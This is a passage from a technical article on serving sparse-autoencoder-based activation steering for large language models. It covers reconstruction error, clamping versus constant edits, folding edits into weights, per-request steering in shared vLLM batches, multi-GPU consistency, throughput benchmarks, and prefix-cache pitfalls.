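Adding ε back also restores any unwanted behaviour it carries. In the toy case, the third coordinate of the activation is 2, and latent 3 represents exactly that direction, but TopK has set latent 3 to zero because latent 4 is larger. Clamping latent 3 to zero to suppress it therefore changes nothing, and the 2 passes through in the error. Clamping it to −2 would work, because x + (−2)(0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 0), but an operator could not tell from the latent's value of zero that −2 is needed.

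Substitution would have removed the 2 without any clamp, which favours substitution when an operator cares more about blocking a behaviour than about answer quality. But substitution also removes everything else in the error on every token, and a behaviour that the SAE does capture still needs an edit.

Information can also end up in the error when an activation points away from a latent's direction, because an ordinary SAE cannot give that latent a negative value. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, identified this limitation as one of two reasons why steering vectors often lose their effect when an SAE reconstructs them. The other is that a steering vector on its own differs from the activations the SAE was trained on. An operator who already has a working steering vector should therefore add the vector itself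 to the activation, not its reconstruction.

Even a reconstruction error of zero would not guarantee reliable steering. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs mathematically, assuming that a model packs more features into an activation than the activation has dimensions. It concludes that an SAE generally fails to recover the true features unless very few of them are present at once. In one example, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The second and third point in opposite directions and partly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Those values reconstruct the activation perfectly (ε = 0), yet the second feature appears at a fifth of its true strength and the third appears to be absent, so an operator watching the third latent would not know there was anything to suppress.

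Later layers can also undo an edit. Goodfire found that it could usually strengthen a behaviour by raising a single latent, but preventing one frequently required setting several latents to negative values. Its SAE often contained "echo" latents that were active on similar text. The sparsity penalty allows this because two latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Goodfire suggested that self-repair, in which the rest of the model restores a feature that the operator has removed from one latent, might also explain the asymmetry. Steering some latents had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectured that the model builds up such a feature over several layers, so an SAE at layer 19 captures only part of it and later layers add the remainder after the edit.

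Goodfire tested neither explanation in that write-up. If the explanations are right, substitution would not solve the problem, because later layers could still rebuild the feature from the other evidence left in the residual stream. The operator would have to edit more latents or attach SAEs at more layers.

### Whether a wider SAE would remove the error

If the error shrank towards zero as SAEs grew, an operator could buy both fidelity and control with more memory. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted a formula to SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-4, and the fit was substantially better when it included a term that does not depend on width. With n latents, of which k are active, the share of the variance that the SAE misses is

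exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term is the floor. With k = 128, the formula gives the following values.

| Width | Part that shrinks with width | Floor | Total variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 18.5% | 17.7% | 36% |
| 1,048,576 | 10.0% | 17.7% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 5.4% | 17.7% | 23% |

The SAE in the last row has 256 times as many weights as the one in the first, but its error is little more than a third lower. Doubling k, the number of active latents, lowers the error floor by only about 6%. The paper suggests that some of the remaining error could be unstructured noise or another kind of structure that sparse latents do not fit.

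Engels and colleagues looked for the source of this floor in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error ε. On held-out data, it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, so wider SAEs reduced only the linear part. At the other layers they examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although few SAEs were available for that comparison.

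To check whether the nonlinear part simply contained features that a larger SAE would learn, they then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. It still affects the model's performance, since both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

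Later work has not settled whether the floor is permanent. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* cites Engels and colleagues as early evidence that scale alone does not explain incomplete reconstruction, but leaves open whether the cause is the architecture or something more ordinary. A year later, McDougall and colleagues still listed the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem for users of Gemma Scope 2.

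An operator who preserves the error has less reason to use a wide SAE. Goodfire reported that SAEs narrower and sparser than the usual ones were better for steering, though probably worse for classifying text. Such SAEs tend to leave a larger error, which would make the model's answers worse under substitution. With an error-preserving edit, the operator can choose the SAE that steers best, which also takes less space to store.

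### Training away the harm

Substitution does less damage if the autoencoder's training takes the language model's predictions into account. Ordinary training only pushes x̂ towards x, regardless of whether the remaining error changes the model's output. End-to-end training runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. This takes a lot of compute, because every training step runs much of the language model.

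*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that the KL penalty is needed only for the last 25 million training tokens, a few percent of a typical budget. Combining it with the usual reconstruction penalty for that phase closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the model without it. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs similarly. They rescaled the KL term at each step to match the size of the reconstruction error, so that one setting controls the balance between the two at every layer and width.

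Fine-tuning changes the values of the SAE's weights but not their number, so inference takes no more compute. But at least half of the loss gap remains, and on other tests of SAE quality, some scores improved and others got worse.

Another approach is to adapt the model to its SAE with LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a model's existing weight matrices. These can adjust the later layers to work better with reconstructed activations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* compared LoRA adapters with KL fine-tuning and linear adapters. All three gave similar improvements, but the gains were not additive when the methods were combined, which suggests that they correct the same easily fixed source of error.

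An engineer can multiply a linear adapter on the SAE's output into W_dec beforehand, so it adds no computation at inference. Merging a LoRA adapter into the model's weights also adds none, but requests that bypass the SAE then run on weights tuned for its reconstructions. Keeping the LoRA adapter separate avoids this, and a rank-16 adapter adds only 0.4% to the arithmetic for a square matrix with 8,192 rows.

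Two other methods improve the reconstruction while the model is running. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with an iterative search called gradient pursuit, which reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. That is a small improvement for the compute involved, since each round of the search can take as much as a full pass through the SAE. They also suggested giving SAEs a dense side channel to carry the part of the error that is a linear function of x. For Llama 3.3 70B, a full-size channel would be an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and would add 134 million operations per token, an eighth as many as Goodfire's SAE encoder uses.

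For steering, adding ε back is an alternative to all of these methods, and it removes the whole loss gap on unsteered tokens without any training. There is then no reason to adapt the model, because the later layers receive the original activation plus the edit. Fine-tuning the SAE could still help if it produced decoder columns that affect the model's behaviour more precisely, but a smaller loss gap does not show that it does. The methods are more useful to researchers who need the model to run entirely on latents they can inspect, and so cannot add ε back.

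## Computing only the latents that are needed

An error-preserving edit, x′ = x + W_dec(h̃ − h), depends only on the latents that change, so a server that steers a few latents can leave most of the SAE off the GPU. How much it must keep there depends on whether the edit is the same on every token or varies with the activation.

### Four kinds of edit

The edit that takes the least compute adds the same amount α of a latent on every token. The change h̃_i − h_i is α regardless of the latent's original value, so the server doesn't need any part of the SAE encoder. It stores one vector, αw_i, and adds it to the activation. An operator who raises twenty latents at one layer by fixed amounts can sum the twenty vectors in advance, so the edit takes no more compute at inference than raising one latent.

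Clamping latent i to a value c requires the latent's natural value as well:

x′ = x + (c − h_i)w_i, where h_i = σ(r_i·x + b_i)

Here r_i is the latent's row of W_enc and b_i is its bias. The server needs one encoder row and one decoder column per clamped latent.

The toy SAE from earlier shows the benefit of the extra row. Latent 4 has a value of 5 on the activation (3, 4, 2) and 0 on (0, 0, 2). Clamping it to 6 adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the first activation and 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the second, so both become (3.6, 4.8, 2). A constant edit of +1 has the same effect on the first activation but changes the second to (0.6, 0.8, 2). Clamping therefore removes the differences in the feature's strength between tokens, which a constant edit preserves.

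An operator may also want to steer only when other latents are active, for example to suppress a coding habit only while the model is writing code. Checking this condition requires the encoder row for each of those other latents, but not the decoder column. The server should compute them from the unedited activation. *Language Model Security Modules* warns that steering could otherwise hide the evidence that a refusal rule relies on.

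The request that takes the most compute is a list of the most active latents on each token. Any of the m latents could be on the list, so the server has to run the full SAE encoder, though it still doesn't need the decoder.

The table below lists the inference costs for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE, which has d = 8,192 and m = 65,536. It leaves out biases and thresholds, which add one or two numbers per latent.

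| Edit or request | SAE weights needed | Size at 16 bits | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant amount of a latent | 8,192 | 16 KiB | 8,192 |
| Clamp one latent | 16,384 | 32 KiB | 32,768 |
| Add a constant amount if 15 other latents meet a condition | 131,072 | 256 KiB | 253,952 |
| List the most active latents | 537 million | 1.07 GB | 1.07 billion |

The model itself performs about 140 billion operations per token, so the arithmetic in the first three rows is negligible. Even a much more ambitious service that tested 1,000 latents on every token would read only 16 MB of encoder rows, 1.5% of the full encoder.

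### Folding an edit into the model's weights

An engineer can remove even the single addition of a constant edit by storing it in the model. A transformer layer ends by multiplying its MLP's hidden units u by a matrix W_down and adding the result to the residual stream. If the layer has an output bias b, replacing it with b + αw gives

W_down u + b + αw

which is what the stream would have received from a separate edit after the layer. Llama's MLPs have no biases, so the engineer has to add one, a vector of 8,192 numbers, and run the model on an engine that accepts it.

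Clamping cannot be built this way. Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that an edit folds into a linear layer if and only if it is affine, that is, of the form Mx + b for some fixed matrix M and vector b. A clamp adds cw_i where the latent is inactive and (c − r_i·x − b_i)w_i where a ReLU latent is active, and no single M and b produce both. A clamp on a ReLU latent does have the form of an extra MLP with one hidden unit, but Llama's MLPs rescale their input and use a different activation function, so an extra Llama MLP could only approximate the clamp.

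Even an affine edit may not fold into the residual stream. The stream after a layer is the stream before it, x_in, plus the layer's output f. Applying the edit to the sum gives

M(x_in + f) + b = Mx_in + Mf + b

The engineer can build Mf + b into the layer's last matrix and bias, but x_in passes straight through, with no weights that could hold M. A constant edit avoids this problem because its M is the identity matrix, which leaves x_in unchanged. For other edits at this point, Zhu and Khalili conclude that the server generally has to apply the matrix during inference. This takes on the order of d² operations for a dense M and far fewer for a low-rank change.

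Engineers can still remove a direction permanently by editing the matrices that write to the stream. In *MidSteer* (2026), multiplying an attention block's output matrix by I − ssᵀ, where s is the direction scaled to length 1, stops that block from writing anything along s. Weight orthogonalization does the same to every matrix that writes to the stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it to remove SAE-derived directions linked to correct code from Gemma 2, with a corruption rate of 83.6%, compared with 19.0% for a control. Orthogonalization is a much broader edit than clamping a latent to zero at one layer, because it removes the direction at every layer and on every token, including tokens on which the latent would have been inactive.

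A folded edit adds no operations and needs no hook or custom inference code, which matters more for speed than the saved addition. But the server uses one set of weights for the whole batch, so every user gets the same α. If one customer wanted α = 4 and another α = −2, the operator would need two copies of a 140 GB model or an edit outside the weights. A folded bias also applies to every token, including the special tokens that mark the start of a text or a turn. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documentation lists steering of special tokens as a setting that users can switch off. *MidSteer* recommends folding for repeated uses such as model-level safety policies, where the operator wants a single setting.

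Using the same vector everywhere may also make steering less effective. Zhu and Khalili tested this on Llama-2-7B, without an SAE, by editing one attention head, where an input-dependent matrix does fold into the weights. The input-dependent edit scored 20.4% on the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Replacing it with its average over the training examples lowered the score to 13.5%. However, a different constant vector, the difference between the average activations for the two classes of examples, scored 18.8%, so most of the loss came from using a poor constant vector.

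### Row selection and the TopK exception

Clamping and conditional steering take little compute only if the server can compute one latent without the others. ReLU and JumpReLU allow this because they act on each latent separately. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024) use JumpReLU with a learned threshold for each latent, so the server has to store the threshold with the latent's encoder row. Some SAEs, including those in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it. An engineer can calculate the effect on each selected latent once and include it in that latent's own bias.

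*Language Model Security Modules* applies row selection to a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 4B. Its rules use 15 of the 262,144 latents. At startup, the server gathers those 15 encoder rows, which take up 77 KB at 16 bits, compared with 1.34 GB for the whole encoder. The selected latents have the same values as in a full pass, up to rounding. Using an SAE with ten times as many latents this way would take no more memory or compute.

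Under TopK, a latent's value depends on the other latents. In the toy SAE with k = 1, the row of latent 3 gives 2 on both (3, 4, 2) and (0, 0, 2). On the first activation, latent 4 has a value of 5, so TopK sets latent 3 to zero. On the second, latent 3 is the largest and keeps its value of 2. The row of latent 3 alone can't distinguish these cases, so an exact clamp on a TopK SAE needs the full encoder. For such SAEs, *Language Model Security Modules* computes all latents before picking out the named ones. Constant edits are unaffected because they don't use the encoder.

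Ignoring the competition can help or harm an edit. In the earlier example, clamping latent 3 to zero on (3, 4, 2) failed because TopK had already set it to zero. Using the raw row value of 2 removes the (0, 0, 2) left in the reconstruction error. But clamping latent 2 to zero the same way subtracts (0, 1, 0), because its row gives 1 on this activation. That value comes only from overlap with latent 4, so the edit weakens a feature the operator did not mean to change.

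A server can avoid the full pass by switching from TopK to a fixed JumpReLU threshold, as Tillman and Mossing did for GPT-4o. In the toy case, no fixed threshold reproduces TopK exactly, because latent 3 has the same raw value on both activations but TopK selects it on only one.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured how replacing TopK with a fixed threshold affects reconstruction in SAEs trained with TopK. The threshold did as well as TopK when it left fewer latents active than in training, and worse when it left more. Training with several values of k at once, a method called Multi-TopK, removed nearly all of the difference. These results describe average reconstruction, and a particular latent may still be active on different tokens after the switch, so an operator should recalibrate any trigger or clamp.

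*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) criticises TopK for forcing the same number of active latents on every text sample. BatchTopK, a related training method, instead keeps the largest values across a whole training batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. On a live server, this rule would make one user's latents depend on other users' text. The standard step, described in *Sparse but Wrong*, is to convert the SAE to JumpReLU after training, with one global threshold. This removes the dependence and makes row selection exact for the converted SAE.

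An operator who needs exact TopK values can still avoid some full encoder passes. TopK either keeps a latent's positive row value or sets it to zero. If a rule requires a latent to exceed 10 and its row gives 6, the rule cannot apply, regardless of the other latents. The server must run the full encoder only when the row gives more than 10. This saves a lot of work when the latent is rarely active, but the encoder must stay in GPU memory, and a single token above the threshold triggers a full encoder read for the batch.

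### Tools that use only part of an SAE

*Sam Marks's Shortform* describes an early practical use of SAE steering. The company Benchify wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program varied inputs to find bugs, without using regular expressions. Prompting against them made the model break other instructions. Tilde Research used SAE latents to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. According to a reply under the post, the code was a forward hook that computed the specified latents and shifted the activation along their decoder directions, which takes less compute than running the whole SAE. The reply adds that the code ran in Hugging Face Transformers, which is much slower than vLLM for serving.

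Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* repository lists the SAEs as TopK models, with k values of 64 and 512, for layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A hook that computes only a few rows cannot reproduce TopK on these SAEs, but detection does not require an exact match. If the operator sets the trigger using raw row values from the start, those values only need to separate code with regular expressions from code without them.

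Other tools skip the encoder. EasySteer, a steering framework that Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built on vLLM, retrieves SAE features through Neuronpedia's API and adds a multiple of the chosen vector to the activation. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* accepts separate requests for the vector of one latent, the activation of one latent on a given text, and the most active latents at each token. These requests need very different amounts of the SAE. Neuronpedia also hosts Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, as its *Fall update* announced. An operator could add a fixed amount of one latent from that SAE by storing only the latent's 16 KiB vector, without ever loading the 4.3 GB checkpoint.

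By default, Neuronpedia's steering tool adds a fixed multiple of the vector. It also offers two methods that measure the activation's component along the vector. One rescales this component, and the other caps it. Both take about 4d operations, as a clamp does, but need only one stored vector because they measure and edit along the same direction. They also work with TopK SAEs, since they don't use the encoder. But the measured component can differ a lot from the latent's value. In the toy case, (3, 4, 2) has a component of 4 along the decoder column of latent 5, although latent 5 is inactive. Removing that component would change the activation to (3, 1.6, −1.2), while clamping latent 5 to zero would not change it.

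Even an edit that adds almost no computation can slow a server. Xu and colleagues added a vector of zeros at one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which takes about a millionth as many operations as running the model. Batch throughput fell by 10% for outputs of up to 128 tokens and by 4% for outputs of up to 2,048. Almost all of that slowdown must come from the way the software applies the edit, so reducing the number of SAE weights further would not have helped.

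### What still requires the full SAE

If the server holds only selected rows, an operator can see only the latents chosen in advance. The Qwen team found the latent behind its unwanted Chinese text by ranking latents on a faulty answer. This would have failed if the server had held only 15 rows for other topics. Learning what latents represent also takes full passes. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre notes that latents come without labels, and that people interpret them by looking at the prompts that activate each one most strongly.

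Some steering methods choose their latents separately for each prompt. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that steering along a single SAE direction did not reliably make Qwen3.5 models refuse harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Their method, REINS, first lets the model begin an unsteered answer. It then ranks all latents, at every layer with an SAE, by how much each supported that beginning, measured by its activation times a gradient. It sets the highest-ranked latents to zero and generates the answer again. The ranking requires running every SAE encoder in full and a backward pass through the model, which serving engines don't normally perform.

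The other half of REINS needs much less computation at inference. Ding and colleagues chose its refusal latents in advance by comparing their activity on 16 pairs of refusal instructions and answers with their activity on ordinary and harmful answers. During generation, the method adds a fixed amount of each latent to the first few tokens, except for any that the prompt-specific ranking has already set to zero. An operator could run just this half with stored decoder columns, but would lose the suppression that adapts to the prompt.

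Unplanned audits are easier to do later. Suppose an operator learns in June that a latent signals fraud and wants to know which conversations activated it in May. If the service kept the text, the operator can run it through the model again with the full SAE attached. The whole replay is prefill, which is much faster than generating the text was. It doesn't have to repeat the steering if the SAE is at the edited layer and no earlier layer was edited, because an edit affects only the layers after it. The same text then produces the same activation just before the edit, apart from small numerical differences.

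Rerunning Llama 3.3 70B takes about 130 times as many operations as running its SAE encoder, so an operator who expects many audits might save activations instead. Goodfire needed about 33 TB to store compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, or 11 KB per token. An uncompressed Llama activation takes 16 KiB per token. Running the encoder once and saving only the active latents, about 121 per token, would reduce this to about 0.5 KB, with two bytes for each latent's index and two for its value. The operator could later search the saved latents for any latent, but couldn't use them to recover the reconstruction error or try a different SAE.

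Operators can also run the full SAE on a sample of live traffic. On the serving GPUs, however, sampling 1% of requests saves much less than 99% of the extra reading time. A generation step shared by 64 requests has a 47% chance of including at least one sampled request, and the GPUs then have to read the whole encoder. Encoding the sample on another machine is better. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for vLLM, can return the residual stream for chosen requests, and a separate GPU could then encode it, so the serving GPUs would not need to hold the SAE.

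Random samples are good for finding common problems but can miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 shows some behaviour, a 1% sample of a million conversations contains one such case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. An operator can improve the odds by adding conversations that users complained about or that were flagged by a few encoder rows, which take little compute to run. The analysis still happens after the model has answered, so it can't change those answers.

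Recorded latents can also show how a new rule would have behaved. *Language Model Security Modules* recorded the values of its named latents in a run without enforcement, then calculated which answers different sets of refusal rules would have blocked. For all six rules together, the result was within a percentage point of actual deployment. This works because a refusal rule doesn't change an answer before blocking it. Steering changes the tokens that follow, so a recording would show where a conditional edit first applies, but not what the model would have written afterwards.

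## Steering separate requests in a shared batch

A steering edit may need only one stored vector, but when many customers share a batch, the server has to apply each edit only to the tokens of the request it belongs to. One customer may be raising a latent while another lowers a different one and a third isn't steering at all.

### Finding a request's tokens

Suppose three requests share a step on Llama 3.3 70B. Request A is unsteered and generating, so it has one token in the step. Request B has just arrived with a 300-token prompt and α = 4 on one latent. Request C is generating with α = −2 on another. vLLM places the tokens end to end in an array with 302 rows and 8,192 columns. Row 0 belongs to A, rows 1 to 300 to B, and row 301 to C. At the next step, B has finished its prompt, so the array has only three rows and C's token has moved to row 2.

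The engine already tracks these boundaries because each token may attend only to its own request's text, so a steering tool can reuse them. According to its package page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, vLLM-Lens reads a list of token boundaries (here 0, 1, 301 and 302) and a list of request IDs, then applies each edit to the matching slice. Each request can have its own vectors, layers, strengths and token positions.

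Working through the slices one by one takes at least one small GPU operation per steered request. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, describe an extension of vLLM that covers the whole array at once. Before each step, it fills in a table with one bit for every pair of request and steering program, and the program's GPU code looks up those bits to find the rows it should edit. A bit can only switch a program on or off. For customers with different latents and strengths, an operator could store a vector and a strength per request, so that the edit becomes

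x′_t = x_t + α_r w_r

where r is the request that token t belongs to, and α_r is zero for unsteered requests. For 64 different vectors on Llama 3.3 70B, the table would take up 1 MiB.

Requests may also differ in which layers they steer. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, trained a small network to choose the layers separately for each yes/no question. On questions where steering had room to help, its choices of three layers achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search on Llama-3-8B and 66% on another 8B model. But using a prediction of the desired answer to choose between two fixed sets of three layers did as well or better in most comparisons. Fixed sets are also easier to serve because the steering code has to cover at most six layers instead of all 32.

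### Two tensors for one residual stream

Between layers, vLLM's Llama code holds the residual stream in two tensors, one for the running total and one for the previous layer's MLP output. The activation x that the SAE was trained on is their sum. The next layer starts by adding the two tensors and normalising the result, which vLLM does in one GPU operation to save a trip to memory.

An operator can make a constant edit by adding αw to either tensor, because the next layer adds the two together. A clamp depends on the latent's current value, which has to be computed from the sum. In the toy case, suppose that (3, 4, 2) is stored as a running total of (1, 4, 0) and an MLP output of (2, 0, 2). Latent 4 has a value of 5 on the sum but only 1.2 on the MLP output. To clamp the latent to 6, a hook that read only the MLP output would add 4.8 instead of 1, and the latent would end up at 9.8.

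Edits that scale with the activation have the same problem. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding a fixed direction, found without an SAE and scaled by the norm of the current activation. In the toy case, using the norm of the MLP output alone would make the edit about half as strong as intended.

When writing the result back, the hook should add only the difference x′ − x to one of the two tensors. If it puts the whole edited activation into one and leaves the other unchanged, the next layer counts part of the stream twice. Xu and colleagues built EasySteer's wrapper to recognise different models' output formats and restore the original structure after the edit.

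### Several GPUs

When several GPUs share a layer, each has a complete copy of the residual stream after the merge, and each must make the same edit to its copy. If only one of eight GPUs added αw, its attention heads and MLP units in the next layer would work from the steered activation, while those on the other seven would work from the original. The next merge would then combine the two kinds of partial result. The copies of the residual stream would also differ from then on, because only one would contain αw. If every GPU added the full vector before the merge, the merge would sum eight copies of it.

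vLLM-Lens therefore steers on every GPU that shares the layer but copies activations out from only one, since all the copies are identical. Similarly, when an operator switches a program on or off, OrigaMI makes the change on all GPUs. If an engineer instead divides the model by depth, with whole layers on different GPUs, only the GPUs that hold the steered layer need the vector.

A shared edit requires no extra communication between GPUs, unlike a sharded SAE, whose partial reconstructions have to be summed. Each GPU stores its own copy of the 16 KiB vector and repeats the same addition. Blum and colleagues measured nine interpretability programs, most of them for steering, on four models. They split a 123-billion-parameter model across eight A100s and each of the others across two. Total throughput fell by 1.84% on average, and programs that changed every layer reduced it the most.

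Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, also steered models of up to 70 billion parameters across four A6000 GPUs, one request at a time. They state that steering did not reduce throughput, but the evidence is weak because their summary of speeds covers runs that recorded activations, and its caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values.

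### EasySteer's benchmark

The 4 to 10% throughput loss quoted earlier for one steered layer comes from a larger benchmark of EasySteer, which Xu and colleagues ran on a single NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They ran the 28-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths problems and compared ordinary vLLM with three steering settings: one vector at one layer, one vector at every layer, and three vectors at every layer. The vectors contained only zeros, so steering could not change the length of the answers, and EasySteer applied them at every token position during generation. The table shows tokens per second.

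| Setting | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,562 |
| One layer | 60.6 (−11%) | 58.6 (−14%) | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 (−21%) | 56.8 (−16%) | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 (−34%) | 52.3 (−23%) | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

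For a single request, time to first token rose from 45 ms to 47–54 ms. The paper also compares EasySteer with two tools that run on Hugging Face Transformers and use fixed batches. With all layers steered and long outputs, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng. The choice of engine therefore affected throughput far more than the number of steered layers did.

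The percentages are larger for single requests because much of the overhead occurs once per step, however many tokens the step contains. For long outputs, a single request took 14.7 ms per token without steering and 17.1 ms with one steered layer, a difference of 2.3 ms. Xu and colleagues do not give the batch size, but if 200 requests had shared each step, their throughput figures would correspond to steps of 26.4 ms without steering and 27.6 ms with it, an increase of 1.2 ms shared by all 200 requests. Steering the other 27 layers as well had a less consistent effect, adding 2.3 ms per token for short outputs and 0.5 ms for long ones. Without error bars, it is hard to say how much of this is noise.

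The unsteered baseline may have been slow. An A6000 can read this model's 3 GB of weights in about 4 ms, yet a step took nearly 15 ms. EasySteer's sample code turns CUDA graphs off, and the paper doesn't specify whether the baseline did too. If so, the percentages understate the slowdown on a normally configured server. Blum and colleagues retested EasySteer on Llama 3.1 8B against a baseline with CUDA graphs on. Running EasySteer without the graphs cut throughput by 56 to 82% across four steering methods. A newer EasySteer mode that records simple additions in the graph came close to OrigaMI, which changed throughput and latency by 0.5 to 5.6%. More complex edits fall back to a mode that runs partly in Python and can lose up to 39%.

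All of EasySteer's figures are for vector additions, not full SAE passes. Blum and colleagues ran SAE encoders inside vLLM on four models. An SAE at one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%. SAEs at five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%, partly because they left less memory for the KV cache.

Vectors of zeros allow a fair comparison of speed, but real steering also changes how many tokens the model writes. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used vectors meant to reduce needless re-checking. The same 1.5B model wrote 40% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. That saving outweighs a 14% loss of speed, whereas an edit that made answers longer would increase generation time further. Tokens per second doesn't measure either change in answer length.

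### Cached prompts

A steering edit after one layer changes the input to every later layer, so it also changes the keys and values those layers compute. For Goodfire's SAE at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, this affects about 30 of the 80 layers. The KV cache of a steered token therefore depends on the steering setting as well as the text.

Because engines reuse caches between requests, one request's steering setting can affect another's answer without producing an error message. Many customers' prompts start with the same system prompt or document, and *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how requests with identical beginnings can share blocks of KV cache and skip that part of prefill. If the first customer steers the prompt and the next does not, the second customer's request will use steered keys and values and may get a partly steered answer. In the opposite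 order, the customer who asked for steering gets less of it than expected.

vLLM identifies a cached block by a hash. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the hash covers the block's tokens, the hash of the preceding block, and extra values such as the ID of a LoRA adapter, the hash of an image or a "cache salt". The documentation does not list a steering setting among them, so a plug-in that edits prompt tokens has to prevent wrong matches itself.

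One solution is to keep a separate cache for each steering setting. As a privacy feature, vLLM lets a request include a salt, which changes the hash of the first block and, because the hashes are chained, of every block after it. An operator could derive the salt from the latents, layers and strengths in use, so that only requests with identical settings share a prefix. For Llama 3.3 70B, a system prompt of 2,000 tokens takes up about 0.66 GB of cache, so 100 settings would need 66 GB. Eight H100s have room for that, but on two H100s about 30 settings would fill all the free memory. The server also has to repeat the prefill for each new setting. Customers will rarely share a cache if they can choose any value of α, but a provider that offers a few fixed strengths keeps most of the benefit of caching.

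In principle, the layers below the edit could still share one cache. An engine could save each prompt token's activation at layer 50 (16 KiB per token) and rerun only the last 30 layers for each new setting. This would avoid about five-eighths of the repeated prefill. But a cache block in vLLM spans all layers, so the engine would need a different memory layout.

An operator can instead leave the prompt alone and steer only generated tokens, so that all customers can use the same cached prompt whatever their settings. Vitenko's method does this, and on GSM8K it cut the tokens generated by a 1.7B model by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. This approach rules out methods such as Dr. No, which Hasanov and colleagues timed, because Dr. No adds its vector only to prompt tokens. Generated tokens also keep attending to unsteered keys and values from the prompt, which could weaken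 an edit meant to change how the model understands a document. The benchmarks described here do not compare the same SAE latents with and without prompt steering, so they do not show how much strength an operator gives up.

The model predicts the first token of the answer from the activation of the last prompt token, so a tool that edits no prompt tokens cannot steer that first token. Nelwan and Wicaksono edit the last token at every generation step, starting with the last token of the prompt. The keys and values of the edited prompt token must then stay out of the shared cache.

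Conversations with several turns cause a further problem, because vLLM also caches blocks that fill up during generation. When the user sends a second message, the first answer becomes part of the prompt. If its blocks are still in the cache, the model reads steered keys and values. If the engine has evicted them to free memory, it recomputes them as prompt text, without the edit. The same conversation could get different answers depending on how busy the server was.

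A hash that includes the steering setting only from the first steered token onwards would prevent wrong matches and still let requests share the cache for the unsteered prompt. To get the same result after an eviction, the engine would also have to record which tokens it steered and repeat the edit. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) solves a similar problem by letting LoRA adapters reuse the base model's cache. An activated LoRA takes effect only after certain tokens in the prompt, and the engine uses that starting point to decide which earlier blocks it can share.

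Current steering tools do not fully address prefix caching. Blum and colleagues note that OrigaMI cannot run different programs on requests that share a cached prefix. EasySteer lets an operator keep an edit out of the prompt by restricting it to the generation phase or to chosen tokens. vLLM-Lens accepts a list of token positions, but its package page does not mention prefix caching. IBM's vLLM Hook lets each request override the steering settings, but Ko and colleagues do not discuss shared prefixes. Until a tool documents how it handles shared prefixes, an operator who steers prompts should use a cache salt or turn prefix caching off.

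### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Let q be the draft model's probability for a proposed token and p the large model's. *LK Losses* (2026) gives the standard rule for accepting the token, which applies when the server samples its output:

probability of acceptance = min(1, p/q)

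When the server rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement using the large model's probabilities. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that if the server always chooses the most likely token, it accepts a drafted token only when that token matches the large model's choice.

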